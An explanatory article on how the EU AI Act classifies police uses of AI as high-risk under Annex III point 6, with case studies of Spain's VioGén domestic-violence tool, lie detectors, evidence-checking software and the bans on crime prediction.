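# Law enforcement uses of AI as high-risk under the EU AI Act (Annex III, point 6)

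## What does the EU's high-risk list say about police AI, and what follows from being on it?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules depend mostly on what people use a system for, and are stricter for uses that pose greater risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

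The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public overview of the law, sets out four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including some forms of crime prediction and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. The second level is high-risk systems, which companies may sell and authorities may use only if the systems meet the Act's requirements. The third level carries lighter duties, chiefly to tell people they are dealing with a machine or machine-made content. The fourth level covers all other systems and adds little or no new obligation.

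Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, from education to border control. Law enforcement is point 6. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, an online copy of the list, gives five uses there, in long legal sentences that come down to this:

- (a) assessing the risk that a person will become a victim of crime;
- (b) lie detection, by polygraph or similar tools;
- (c) evaluating how reliable evidence is during an investigation or prosecution;
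- (d) assessing the risk that a person will offend or reoffend, if not solely from profiling, or assessing personality traits or past criminal behaviour;
- (e) profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes.

Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as likely behaviour.

The fullest official account of where these items begin and end is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It explains why the legislators picked out policing at all: the police hold far more power than the people they deal with, and a faulty output can end in surveillance, arrest or detention. It also treats the list as exhaustive. Software that schedules patrol shifts, microphones that pick up gunshots and cameras that catch drivers running red lights are all police AI, and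 none of them is on it. (Biometric tools, such as facial recognition, have their own entry in point 1.)

These guidelines are still a draft, which the European Commission published for consultation on 19 May 2026. No final version appears to have followed by early December, and even a final version would not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, though the firm expects national supervisors to follow the Commission's reading.

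### Who counts as law enforcement

All five items apply only to systems that the provider intends for use by law enforcement authorities, by someone acting on their behalf, or by EU bodies that support them. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The Act takes its definition of a law enforcement authority from the Law Enforcement Directive, Directive (EU) 2016/680, which is the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice. The definition covers public authorities with the power to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crimes or to carry out criminal penalties, and other bodies to which national law gives public powers for those purposes.

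The European Commission applies this as a functional test, based on the task the law gives a body rather than the body's name. Police, public prosecutors, prisons, and probation and parole services all meet it. So do criminal courts, though few people would call them law enforcement. The Commission argues that the two laws share a definition and so should be read the same way, but it limits this conclusion to the AI Act. As a result, a program that estimates for a judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend falls under point 6, and potentially also under the separate entry for the administration of justice.

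At EU level, the draft names Europol, which supports national police forces; Eurojust, which brings prosecutors and judges together across borders; and the European Public Prosecutor's Office. Frontex, the border agency, counts only insofar as its work amounts to law enforcement.

Customs and tax authorities are harder to classify because many of them do both criminal investigations and administrative work. A customs office is a law enforcement authority while it investigates smuggling as a crime, but not while it calculates duties or checks that a consignment meets food safety rules. An AI system meant only for that administrative work is not on the list. The same applies to financial intelligence units when they analyse reports under anti-money-laundering law as an administrative task.

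Governments cannot decide whether an offence counts as criminal just by relabelling it, because "criminal offence" is a concept of EU law. For offences that EU law does not regulate, the draft points to tests from European case law: how national law classifies the offence, what kind of offence it is, and how severe the penalty can be.

Point 6 covers private firms when an authority delegates part of its work to them or asks for their help in a particular case, but not when they act for themselves. The draft's example is an accounting firm that runs money-laundering detection to meet its own legal duty. Point 6 does not cover the firm's software for that reason, even though the firm may well find crimes.

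Article 2(3) excludes from the Act any system marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of body is involved. Because of the word "exclusively", the European Commission treats a system as high-risk if its provider offers it to both police and intelligence services, and the provider owes the full set of duties. The same holds if the two services build the system together and the police are meant to use it. In either case, the police owe the duties of a user, but the intelligence service can run the same software without any. If a country's intelligence service also investigates crimes, as some do, point 6 covers the systems meant for that part of its work.

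### Listing a use does not permit it

Point 6 covers the systems it lists only "in so far as their use is permitted" under EU or national law. According to the European Commission, being on the list does not authorise the police to use a system. Any use still has to satisfy the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, other EU legislation and national law. If a country's criminal procedure bars lie detectors from interrogations, their inclusion in point 6(b) does not change that. A police force therefore has to establish separately whether it may use a tool and, if so, what obligations it has under the AI Act.

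A system's classification depends on the purpose its provider sets for it, and the provider must determine the classification before the system reaches the market. This gives vendors some influence over the classification through how they describe their products. Article 25 partly limits this by treating an organisation as the provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it adapts a system not classed as high-risk to a listed purpose. This would apply to a police force that set up a general chatbot to score the credibility of witnesses.

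### The filter, and why profiling defeats it

A system that matches one of the five items is not high-risk if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision and so poses no significant risk of harm. The Commission calls this exemption, set out in Article 6(3), the filter. To use it, the provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions.

The first condition is that the system performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured text into structured data or spotting duplicates. The second is that it improves the result of work a human has already completed. The third is that it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter. The fourth is that it performs a preparatory task, such as indexing or searching files before the assessment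 begins.

The European Commission reads all four exemptions narrowly. Sorting documents into fixed folders is procedural, but labelling them "useful" or "less useful" is a judgement on the case. A tool that improves finished work may flag errors in it but may not reach a substantially different answer. Giving an officer general background counts as preparation, but making a specific recommendation on the case does not. The draft's policing examples of exempt tools are a program that checks whether a probation officer has filled in every field of a risk assessment form and another that gathers prior convictions and probation reports into a case file.

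A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. Processing counts as profiling if it is automated, uses personal data, and aims to evaluate something about a person. Any AI system's processing is automated. Grouping people by age or height does not necessarily evaluate them, but predicting how they will behave does. Statistics about groups that involve no personal data are not profiling until someone applies the resulting profile to individuals.

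This rule greatly limits the filter's use in point 6. Item (e) covers profiling by definition, so the filter can never exempt a system listed there. The draft also classifies its central examples under (a) and (d) as profiling, such as tools that rate the danger to a victim of domestic violence or the chance that a defendant will reoffend. The filter therefore applies mostly to software that does clerical tasks related to an assessment.

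The Commission assesses a product's modules as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, so splitting a product into harmless-looking modules does not avoid high-risk classification. The Commission applies the same approach to AI agents that work together through linked actions.

In the European Commission's reading, adding a human reviewer does not take a police AI system out of the high-risk category. Vendors often stress that an officer makes the final decision, but on this reading the classification depends on the system's purpose, and a reoffending score has the same purpose whether or not a person reads it before acting. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or a refinement of finished work. The Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so it would be odd if meeting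 that requirement took a system out of the category.

The provider itself judges whether the filter applies. It must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to require less information in the database entry, but kept the duty to register. National supervisors can ask for the assessment, overrule it, and penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

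### What providers and police forces must do

If a system stays high-risk, its provider has the heavier obligations, set out in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and the provider must examine them for bias. This standard is hard to meet in policing because arrest records reflect where officers patrolled as well as where crimes took place. The system must log events automatically, so that someone can later reconstruct how it behaved, and it must come with instructions that state its accuracy and limits. Its design must let the people overseeing it understand its output, avoid trusting it too much, override it, and stop the system.

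Before selling the system, the provider must establish that it meets these requirements. For the five uses in point 6, the provider does this without an outside body. It checks its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Software for scoring suspects may therefore get its first independent review only when a supervisory authority asks for the documentation. Biometric systems under point 1 can require an outside assessment.

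The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, usually a police force. Article 26 requires it to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and ensure that the data it enters suit the system's purpose. It must also keep the logs for at least six months, and suspend use and report if it finds a serious risk. Where the system helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must normally tell them so. In law enforcement, this notice is governed by the Law Enforcement Directive, which lets states delay or withhold information that would harm an investigation.

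Article 27 also requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use the system. A police force has to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people the use is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what happens if things go wrong, including how people can complain. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission published a draft template for this assessment in November 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to the authority that supervises them.

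### Special terms for the police

The Act softens several of these duties for law enforcement, and nearly all of the softening concerns secrecy.

Most high-risk systems are registered in a public section of the EU database, but under Article 49(4), those used in law enforcement, migration and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national supervisors can open. These entries are also shorter, because providers leave out the description of the system's data and operating logic, and police forces leave out the summary of their fundamental rights assessment. A journalist or a defence lawyer therefore cannot use the database to find out which forces use a reoffending score. The secure section also holds systems in these areas whose providers have claimed an exemption from high-risk status. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission encourages buyers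 to check the database to verify that the provider has claimed the exemption, but on the wording of Article 49(4), a police force has no access to that section.

A second set of exceptions protects what the Act calls "sensitive operational data", which is data from police work whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. Police forces do not have to give this data to the provider when they report on how a system performs. If a force built the system itself, the technical documentation stays on its premises, and supervisors' staff need the right security clearance to see it.

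The third exception, in Article 46, allows a supervisor to authorise a high-risk system before its conformity check is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security. In an urgent case, or one involving a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, the police may start using the system without this authorisation and request it during or after the use. If the supervisor refuses, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced. This may offer people little protection, since officers may already have acted on the output.

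Data protection authorities, or other bodies that meet the same conditions of independence under the Law Enforcement Directive, supervise high-risk police AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor does this for Europol and other EU bodies. Supervisors may not interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so the fines a police force risks for breaking the rules will differ by country.

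### When the duties begin

Almost none of these duties apply yet. Under the original Act, they would have started on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Eight of the nine bans have applied since February 2025. For now, a police force that scores detainees for their risk of reoffending must comply with the bans and data protection law, but it has no high-risk duties.

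The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules because the technical standards on how providers can comply were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment bodies, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. The delay in the standards is well documented. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, only in October 2026. Late standards explain the delay better for providers than for police forces, which can train their officers and assess whom a system might harm without a technical standard. However, the official template for that assessment is still a draft.

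Systems already in use have longer to comply. Article 111, as adopted in 2024, applied the high-risk rules to systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 only if their design changed significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities had to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they changed. AI components of the EU's large databases for borders, migration and criminal records, such as the Schengen Information System and Eurodac, had until 31 December 2030 if they were in service before 2 August 2027.

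When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it tied the first of these cut-offs to the new start date and kept the 2030 deadline for public authorities. Under the proposal, a police force that buys a risk-scoring tool in November 2027 could use it unchanged for more than two and a half years before having to comply with the high-risk rules. A force that buys a newly launched tool of the same kind a month later would have to comply with all of them from the first day.

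In 2024, well before the delay, the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, an alliance of migrants' rights and digital rights groups, objected that AI in the migration databases would escape the rules until 2030. The complaint that old systems escape holds for police tools only until then, because the exemption for unchanged systems ends for public authorities, though not for private users. Until 2030, the exemption still creates a poor incentive, since a force can avoid the duties by leaving an ageing system alone but takes them on if it has the system substantially redesigned, perhaps to make it fairer.

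## Which tools count as assessing victims, detecting lies or checking evidence?

Items (a), (b) and (c) of point 6 cover very different software, but the legislators had similar concerns about all of it. In *Recital 59* of the EU AI Act, they explain that a poorly trained or tested system can single people out unjustly, and that suspects struggle to challenge a result in court if they cannot find out how the system produced it.

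### Who may become a victim

The European Commission sets three conditions that a system must meet to fall under item (a). The provider must intend the system for law enforcement authorities, or for bodies that act for or support them. The system must assess the risk to a person, not to a place, object, event or organisation. The risk must be of becoming the victim of a crime in the future, which excludes accidents and administrative breaches. The harm may be physical, mental, emotional or financial.

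The Commission's "classic example" of a tool for assessing victims is one that rates the danger to someone who reports domestic violence. This category also includes systems that help a criminal court decide on a restraining order, and systems that score how likely a person is to be trafficked, using signs such as missing documents or travel with an unrelated adult. It excludes programs that forecast where crimes or road accidents will happen, cameras that predict a crush in a crowd, and drones that scan a crime scene for weapons, because these examine surroundings rather than a particular person's vulnerability.

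If a risk score is too low and officers trust it, they may withhold protection from someone who needs it. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government (2025) cites a study in which the Basque Country's tool for severe domestic violence identified only 48% of high-risk cases. According to the Commission, a score that is too high can lead to unwanted surveillance and welfare checks, psychological harm, stigma and a damaged reputation.

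### How VioGén works

The best-known system of this kind in Europe is VioGén, which Spain's interior ministry launched in July 2007 to assess women who report violence by a partner or former partner. By January 2025 the police had used it for more than 7.1 million risk assessments, covering over 831,500 women. The current version, VioGén 2, follows a protocol in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which took effect on 30 June 2025.

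A police officer, never the woman herself, fills in the risk form. The officer is supposed to check her account against other sources, such as the accused man, witnesses, relatives and documents, and marks each risk indicator as present, absent or unknown. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), questions have included whether the man used a weapon, whether there were economic problems and whether he showed controlling behaviour. The software then assigns one of four risk levels, which the officer may raise but not lower.

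Each level carries compulsory police measures, on top of those for the levels below it. The main ones are:

| Level | For the woman | For the accused man |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Safety advice, 24-hour contact numbers, calls or visits | Request to hand over weapons if he has a licence |
| Medium | Occasional random checks at her home, workplace and children's schools; an escort to court if there may be a risk | Regular checks that he obeys court orders |
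| High | If police have not found him, discussion of a move to relatives or a shelter | Frequent random checks on his movements; request to prosecutors for an electronic tag |
| Extreme | Permanent protection in person | Intensive control of his movements |

If nothing further happens, officers reassess extreme cases within 72 hours, high ones within seven days and medium ones within 30 days. The software sends a report to the judge and prosecutor, and flags cases it classes as potentially lethal.

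The one-way override guards against missed danger but makes false alarms more likely, and some of the harm from a false alarm falls on the man, who may not have been convicted of anything. The ministry describes VioGén's output as the probability of violent reoffending, which is a prediction about him as much as about her, so the system could arguably fall under item (d) too. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), a paper on describing AI risks in machine-readable form, places VioGén under item (a). It suggests that point 5(a), on eligibility for essential public assistance, might also apply because the score helps decide who gets police protection.

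### What an outside audit found

Eticas, a foundation that examines algorithms, repeatedly offered the Spanish ministry a free, confidential audit, but the ministry did not accept. Eticas therefore audited the earlier version of VioGén from outside, starting in 2021, with the Ana Bella Foundation. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* describes the method as reverse engineering, which means working out how a system behaves without access to its internal design. The auditors also interviewed women whose cases had gone through VioGén.

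Eticas found that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (The Star, 2024) reports that Spanish officials gave about the same figure. Only 35% of the women interviewed had learned their score. Eticas also calculated that one in seven women who went to the police for protection in 2021 received it, and criticized the algorithm for giving too little weight to psychological violence.

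The 95% figure is the most reliable of these, but it does not prove that officers defer to the algorithm, since they would also agree with a score that was usually right. Sanz Gallardo argues in *AI that suggests solutions* that they do defer, because an officer who first sees a "low risk" score interprets the rest of the case accordingly, and officers with heavy workloads are less likely to reconsider. The one-in-seven figure shows how strictly Spain rationed protection, but showing that the algorithm rationed it wrongly would require knowing how many of the other six in seven were in danger.

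Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) quotes ministry data showing that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those rated at low risk, reported further harm. As expected, the rate was higher in the low-risk group than in the negligible-risk group. These figures are hard to compare with those for women rated at high risk, though, because police protection should prevent some of the attacks that the system predicts.

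VioGén 2 abolished the lowest category, "no risk appreciated", so the scale now starts at "low". The ministry conceded that the old label was hard to reconcile with cases in which serious assaults followed. But protection at the lowest level is still mostly advice and contact, so a more accurate score would help women in danger more than this change does. The new protocol also requires officers to tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, which addresses one of the audit's complaints.

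### Whether VioGén is AI at all

Item (a) applies only to AI systems, and VioGén may not be one. The EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions. Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written solely by people.

The Spanish Ministry of the Interior's public description of VioGén, *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence*, calls it an actuarial model that combines expert knowledge with statistical models. *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain* (2024) compares VioGén with two other Spanish tools and identifies only one of the three, VeriPol, as using AI. Sanz Gallardo, however, treats VioGén as AI throughout.

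The answer depends on what counts as inference. When an officer submits the form, the program may only add up fixed weights, as a person could with a calculator. But if the ministry's statisticians derived those weights from past cases, the rules came partly from data. The Act also does not require a system to keep learning after its release. The definition seems wide enough to include such a model, though that reading would also cover much ordinary actuarial scoring. Sanz Gallardo, drawing on the audit, notes that the ministry has not disclosed the exact formula or its weights, so outsiders cannot easily settle the matter.

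A switch to machine learning would remove most of the doubt about whether VioGén counts as AI. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) tested that approach on more than 40,000 VioGén reports and found that it outperformed the existing algorithm. The ministry therefore has a reason to avoid the more accurate method, because using it would more clearly bring the high-risk duties. Even if VioGén 2 already counts as AI, it entered service before the cut-off for existing systems, so the police would not have to meet those duties until August 2030 unless the system were significantly redesigned.

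### Lie detectors

Item (b) covers AI systems that police use "as polygraphs or similar tools". A polygraph records heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweat. An examiner compares a person's reactions to different questions to infer whether the person is lying. A traditional machine whose chart a human reads is not an AI system, so item (b) concerns software that does some of the interpreting.

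The European Commission names several similar tools, all based on the idea that lying causes stress or mental effort that shows in the body. Voice stress analysis looks for signs of tension in speech. Eye tracking follows a person's gaze and measures whether their pupils widen, as they can during hard thinking. Brain imaging looks for activity that researchers associate with deception. Other tools analyse body language or micro-expressions, split-second facial movements that supposedly reveal a hidden emotion.

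The weak step in each case is inferring deception from physical signs of fear or mental effort. A sensor may measure a racing pulse or a wide pupil accurately, but an innocent person under interrogation has good reasons to be frightened and to think hard, and a practised liar may show neither sign. More precise measurement does not fix this, nor does a better algorithm if the signal does not distinguish liars from truthful people.

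Even a fairly good lie detector would wrongly flag many people if most of those tested were telling the truth. Suppose a tool classifies 80% of liars and 80% of truthful people correctly, and police use it on 100 people, ten of whom are lying. It flags eight liars and 18 truthful people, so more than two thirds of the people it flags are telling the truth. The Commission gives no accuracy figures for any of these methods in its account of item (b).

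Three of the Commission's examples fall outside the item. The first is a sensor that monitors police officers for tiredness or stress. The second is software that spots inconsistencies in how different examiners interpret similar polygraph tests. The third transcribes interviews and marks changes in pitch or pace without drawing conclusions about truthfulness. The case for excluding the third is weak, because a detective who sees a mark beside an alibi can easily conclude that the alibi is false.

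### The boundary with emotion recognition

Emotion recognition has its own entry in Annex III, point 1(c), which applies to private users as well as the police. The Commission distinguishes it from lie detectors by purpose, since lie detectors infer deception while emotion recognition infers states such as anger or sadness from biometric data. The Commission adds that emotion recognition typically works without physical contact, and that police might use it to decide which video footage to look at first.

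A tool's purpose is a better guide than physical contact to whether it falls under item (b), since the item covers a camera that reads micro-expressions without touching anyone. But purpose does not always separate item (b) from point 1, which covers emotion recognition. Some lie detectors treat fear as a sign of lying, and the Commission accepts that such a system may fall under both. The Act's definition of emotion recognition also includes inferring a person's intentions, which could plausibly include an intention to deceive.

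A biometric system under point 1 may need an outside assessment, so a company that sells a lie detector has a reason to describe its product as a measure of truthfulness and play down any emotions it detects.

### Whether to ban lie detectors instead

The case for a ban starts from the weak link between bodily signs and lying. High-risk duties can make a provider document its tool, test it and train the people who use it, but they cannot make bodily signs a reliable way to detect lies. The CE mark could even make the results look more trustworthy. The Act also seems inconsistent, because legislators banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but did not extend that ban to police interrogations. They banned it partly because they doubted its scientific basis, and a suspect under interrogation has more to lose than a job applicant and is less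 able to refuse.

The reply is that item (b) does not itself authorise the use of lie detectors, so national law can still bar them from interrogations and courtrooms. Where national law allows them, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, so providers should not be able to lawfully sell tools that do not work. Regulating these tools rather than banning them also leaves room for a better method if someone develops one.

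The first half of this reply is stronger than the second. The Act sets no minimum accuracy for lie detectors, and providers judge their own compliance before sale. Where national law permits these tools, a suspect would depend on a supervisor stepping in later or a court giving the result little weight. A ban therefore looks like the safer choice, at least for interrogations.

### Checking evidence

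Item (c) covers AI systems only when they evaluate how reliable evidence is during an open criminal investigation or prosecution. The Commission understands this as judging how trustworthy, accurate and credible the evidence is. Software that checks whether CCTV footage is a deepfake therefore falls under item (c), although the legislators dropped a separate entry for deepfake detection. So does software that looks for forged signatures, or that examines a file's location data and editing history to check whether the file is authentic.

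The item also covers programs that assess a witness or informant by checking whether their statements are consistent with each other and with known facts, or how accurate their information was in earlier cases. Such a program uses personal data to evaluate a person's reliability. This appears to be profiling, which would rule out any use of the filter.

VeriPol, the tool that *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain* identified as using AI, is harder to classify. Spanish police piloted it to flag false robbery reports and dropped it in 2024, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. It looked for lies in a report rather than in bodily responses, so it does not closely resemble a polygraph. Item (c) fits its purpose better, but that item covers tools used during an investigation or prosecution, and a robbery report normally comes before either. A provider could argue that a tool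 that screens incoming reports falls under neither item, even though a wrong flag could turn a victim into a suspect.

The Commission excludes tools that process evidence without rating its reliability. These include tools for search, translation, transcription, data recovery, image enhancement and crime scene reconstruction. It also excludes software that identifies a weapon by comparing the marks on a bullet with a database, which it regards as a way of searching records. In its view, these tools prepare material for human experts to examine.

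### Where processing shapes belief

That reasoning is least convincing for image enhancement. Older techniques adjust contrast or remove blur, but a generative model can fill in missing detail with whatever its training data make likely. If it turns a smudge into a readable number plate, investigators have evidence that did not exist before, and they may trust it more because it is sharp. The software stays outside item (c) because it has not evaluated evidence, yet it has strongly affected what investigators believe.

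Search tools can affect which evidence investigators assess. An investigator with 200,000 seized messages will read the ones at the top of the results. If a message that supports the suspect's alibi ranks 5,000th, investigators might never judge its reliability. Ballistic matching bears even more directly on guilt, because a match can link a suspect's gun to a killing.

The Commission's line follows the wording of the Act, which refers to evaluating the reliability of evidence, not to influencing an investigation. Without that limit, item (c) would cover almost every program that detectives use. But the line does not depend on how much harm a tool could cause. A forged-signature detector used in a minor fraud case is subject to all the duties for high-risk systems, while an image enhancer used in a murder case may be subject to none. The defence in the murder case would then have to rely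 on criminal procedure and expert witnesses to expose an error, without the documentation those duties require.

Under the Commission's rule on combined systems, an enhancer that feeds an authenticity checker could become high-risk along with it, but an enhancer sold and used separately remains outside the high-risk category.

Nearly identical software can also be classified differently depending on its purpose. The Commission excludes a tool that sorts online child abuse images into new material, known material and deepfakes, because it is meant to help police prioritise. A tool that checks whether a particular image in a prosecution is a deepfake falls under item (c), even though both tools may use the same detector.

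### A tool that only sorts files

Suppose investigators in a fraud case have thousands of documents and want to know which are genuine. A program sorts them into invoices, contracts and bank statements, and a forensic accountant then checks each one. In a similar example, the Commission exempts the program through the filter because sorting is a narrow procedural task that does not affect the judgement of reliability. It also exempts a program that indexes and tags financial documents before someone checks them against bank records. If the vendor of the sorting program added a folder for "probable forgeries", the program would be doing part of the accountant's job and would lose the exemption.

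The draft is less clear about whether such a program needs the filter at all. The Commission lists indexing and document clustering among the tasks that fall outside item (c), yet it treats indexing done while evaluating evidence as inside the item but exempt. The provider has to document its assessment and register the system if the program is exempt, but not if it falls outside the item. Whether a vendor of ordinary document software has these duties may therefore depend on whether its brochure mentions checking evidence.

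## Where do the bans on crime prediction and live facial recognition end and the high-risk rules begin?

Article 5 of the AI Act bans two uses of AI that are similar to police uses on the high-risk list. Article 5(1)(d) bans certain predictions of whether a person will commit a crime, and Article 5(1)(h) bans most live facial recognition by police in public places. Both bans have exceptions, and a police system that fits an exception is generally high-risk. The EU's Digital Omnibus did not change either ban.

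### What the crime prediction ban covers

The crime prediction ban applies to AI systems that use only profiling or a person's personality traits and characteristics to estimate how likely that person is to commit a criminal offence. Companies may not sell such a system for this purpose, and nobody may use one. According to recital 42, people should be judged on their actual behaviour. Its examples of characteristics include nationality, place of birth, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

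The scope of the crime prediction ban depends largely on the word "solely". The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, say that other information can take a system outside the ban only if it is "real, substantial and meaningful". A vendor could not avoid the ban by adding one trivial input to a score based on nationality and debt.

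The Act also exempts AI systems from the crime prediction ban when they support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in criminal activity, provided that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. Recital 42 refers to cases where the police already have a reasonable suspicion. In one of the Commission's examples, police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they discussed buying weapons in dark web chat groups. Software then combines crime-location data with number-plate records of the suspects' cars. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines define "objective and verifiable" facts, so police and vendors have to work from examples like this one.

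The ban on crime prediction also covers more private firms than point 6 does. It can cover a bank that is legally required to predict money laundering, whereas point 6 covers private firms only when they work for an authority. Neither applies to a company that profiles customers purely to protect its own business.

### Four tools compared

The Commission's examples, from the 2025 guidelines and the 2026 draft on high-risk systems, place four kinds of tool as follows:

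| Tool | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorism risk score built from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status | Banned | It uses only personal characteristics |
| A reoffending score for someone the police have arrested or a court has convicted | High-risk, item (d) | The arrest or conviction links the person to a crime |
| A system that picks out possible suspects when a child goes missing, using registered sex offenders' past crimes and movements | High-risk, item (e) | It profiles people during an investigation, using past crimes and other verifiable facts |
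| A map of likely burglaries that names nobody | Neither | It assesses places |

The missing-child case falls outside the crime-prediction ban for a simpler reason than the one the European Commission gives. Its 2025 guidelines describe the ban as applying, in principle, to future crimes or crimes that may be under way. If someone has already abducted the child, police who use software to look for the culprit are investigating a past crime, not predicting one. The Commission instead argues that the system does not rely solely on profiling because it uses past offences and other verifiable facts, an argument with much wider consequences for people with criminal records.

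Another of the draft's examples under item (e) is closer to the crime prediction ban than the Commission acknowledges. It monitors online posts and flags users for possible extremist affiliation, based on their language, posting patterns and contacts. The Commission describes the system as predicting likely future behaviour and explains why it is not banned social scoring, but does not discuss the crime prediction ban. A provider could argue that the flag concerns someone's views rather than a future offence, and that posts are actual behaviour. But if police use the flag to predict who will commit a terrorist attack, and have no other facts about the person, the ban should apply.

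### Maps that name nobody

Forecasts of where and when crime will happen fall outside both the ban and point 6 because they do not assess a particular person. The draft applies this even to software that gives whole neighbourhoods a "criminality score".

Fair Trials' *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction systems* criticises this gap. The campaign group had called for a full ban, and argues that geographic systems reinforce racism and discrimination in policing. This is plausible, because if police send more patrols to a district based on its score, they will record more offences there, and the new records can raise the score again. Residents then face more stops, even though the software has never processed their names. A burglary map based on victims' reports is less prone to this problem than a drugs map based on arrests, but the Act treats the two alike.

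A crime map can lose its exemption from the ban if someone uses its output to assess individuals. The European Commission gives the example of a system that links a high-crime area to a resident's address and uses the link to predict whether the resident will offend. The ban applies if the prediction rests solely on profiling.

### Two readings of item (d)

Item (d) does not make clear whether it covers tools that use only criminal records. It covers systems that assess the risk of offending or reoffending "not solely on the basis of" profiling, and then adds "or to assess personality traits and characteristics or past criminal behaviour". Because the added part has its own verb, it reads most naturally as a separate use. On that reading, a system that assesses someone's past crimes is listed whether or not it uses any other information.

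Recital 59 of the EU AI Act words the item differently, with no second verb. It lists "the assessment of personality traits" and past criminal behaviour directly after profiling, so "not solely" applies to all three. On this wording, a risk score based on past crimes alone would fall outside the item.

The European Commission's draft adopts both readings. Paragraph 366 follows the recital, and paragraph 367 begins by excluding systems based solely on past criminal behaviour. Paragraph 367 then describes the uses in item (d) as alternatives, any one of which makes a system high-risk unless the ban applies. It cites recital 59 for this, although the recital's grammar supports the opposite reading. Paragraph 368 does not resolve the conflict because it covers only when an assessment rests solely on profiling.

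A prison program might predict reoffending from only the number, type and dates of a prisoner's convictions. If assessing past crimes is a separate use under item (d), the program is high-risk unless it is banned. If the recital's reading is correct, the program falls outside item (d). It might then be banned, because predicting behaviour automatically from personal data is profiling, and the program does nothing else. But if a conviction counts as a verifiable fact that lifts the ban, as the Commission believes, the program would be neither banned nor high-risk. Item (e) would not cover it either, because that item covers detecting, investigating and prosecuting crimes and does not mention carrying out sentences. A crude tool would therefore be subject to fewer requirements than one that also considered a prisoner's progress.

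The separate-use reading avoids this result and fits the wording of the item better. Courts use recitals to interpret an EU law's articles but cannot use them to override the text. The draft also gives the example of a prison tool that predicts reoffending from prior criminal record, violence in prison "or" socio-economic data. The "or" supports the separate-use reading because it suggests that the record alone is enough. This reading makes item (d) broad. It would cover a program that assessed how impulsive prisoners are to assign them to therapy, even though the program predicted no crime. That seems a smaller problem than leaving record-only scores without rules.

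### Do people with records lose the ban's protection?

If a past conviction counts as a verifiable fact linked to a crime, the ban may protect only people without a criminal record. The Commission's examples lend some support to this objection. In the 2026 draft, police calculate a reoffending score for young suspects soon after detaining them. The Commission treats the detention as showing that verifiable facts exist, although it shows only that the police suspect someone. In the 2025 guidelines, a judge deciding on pre-trial detention may use a tool trained on past criminal history, age group, social behaviour, income and employment status. Several of these inputs resemble the personal characteristics that concerned the legislators.

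The exception's wording does not clearly fit these cases. It refers to assessing a person's "involvement" in criminal activity, but a parole board already knows that the prisoner committed the crime and wants to know what the prisoner will do next. Another part of the wording favours the Commission, because the facts need only have a link to "a criminal activity". Where the legislators wanted a link to one particular crime, as in Article 26(10) on searching recorded footage, they wrote "the offence".

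There is also a practical argument against a ban that covers everyone with a criminal record. Courts and parole boards would still have to judge the risk of reoffending, but they would lose a tool for doing so. An EU directive requires such an assessment for people prosecuted for or convicted of sexual offences against children.

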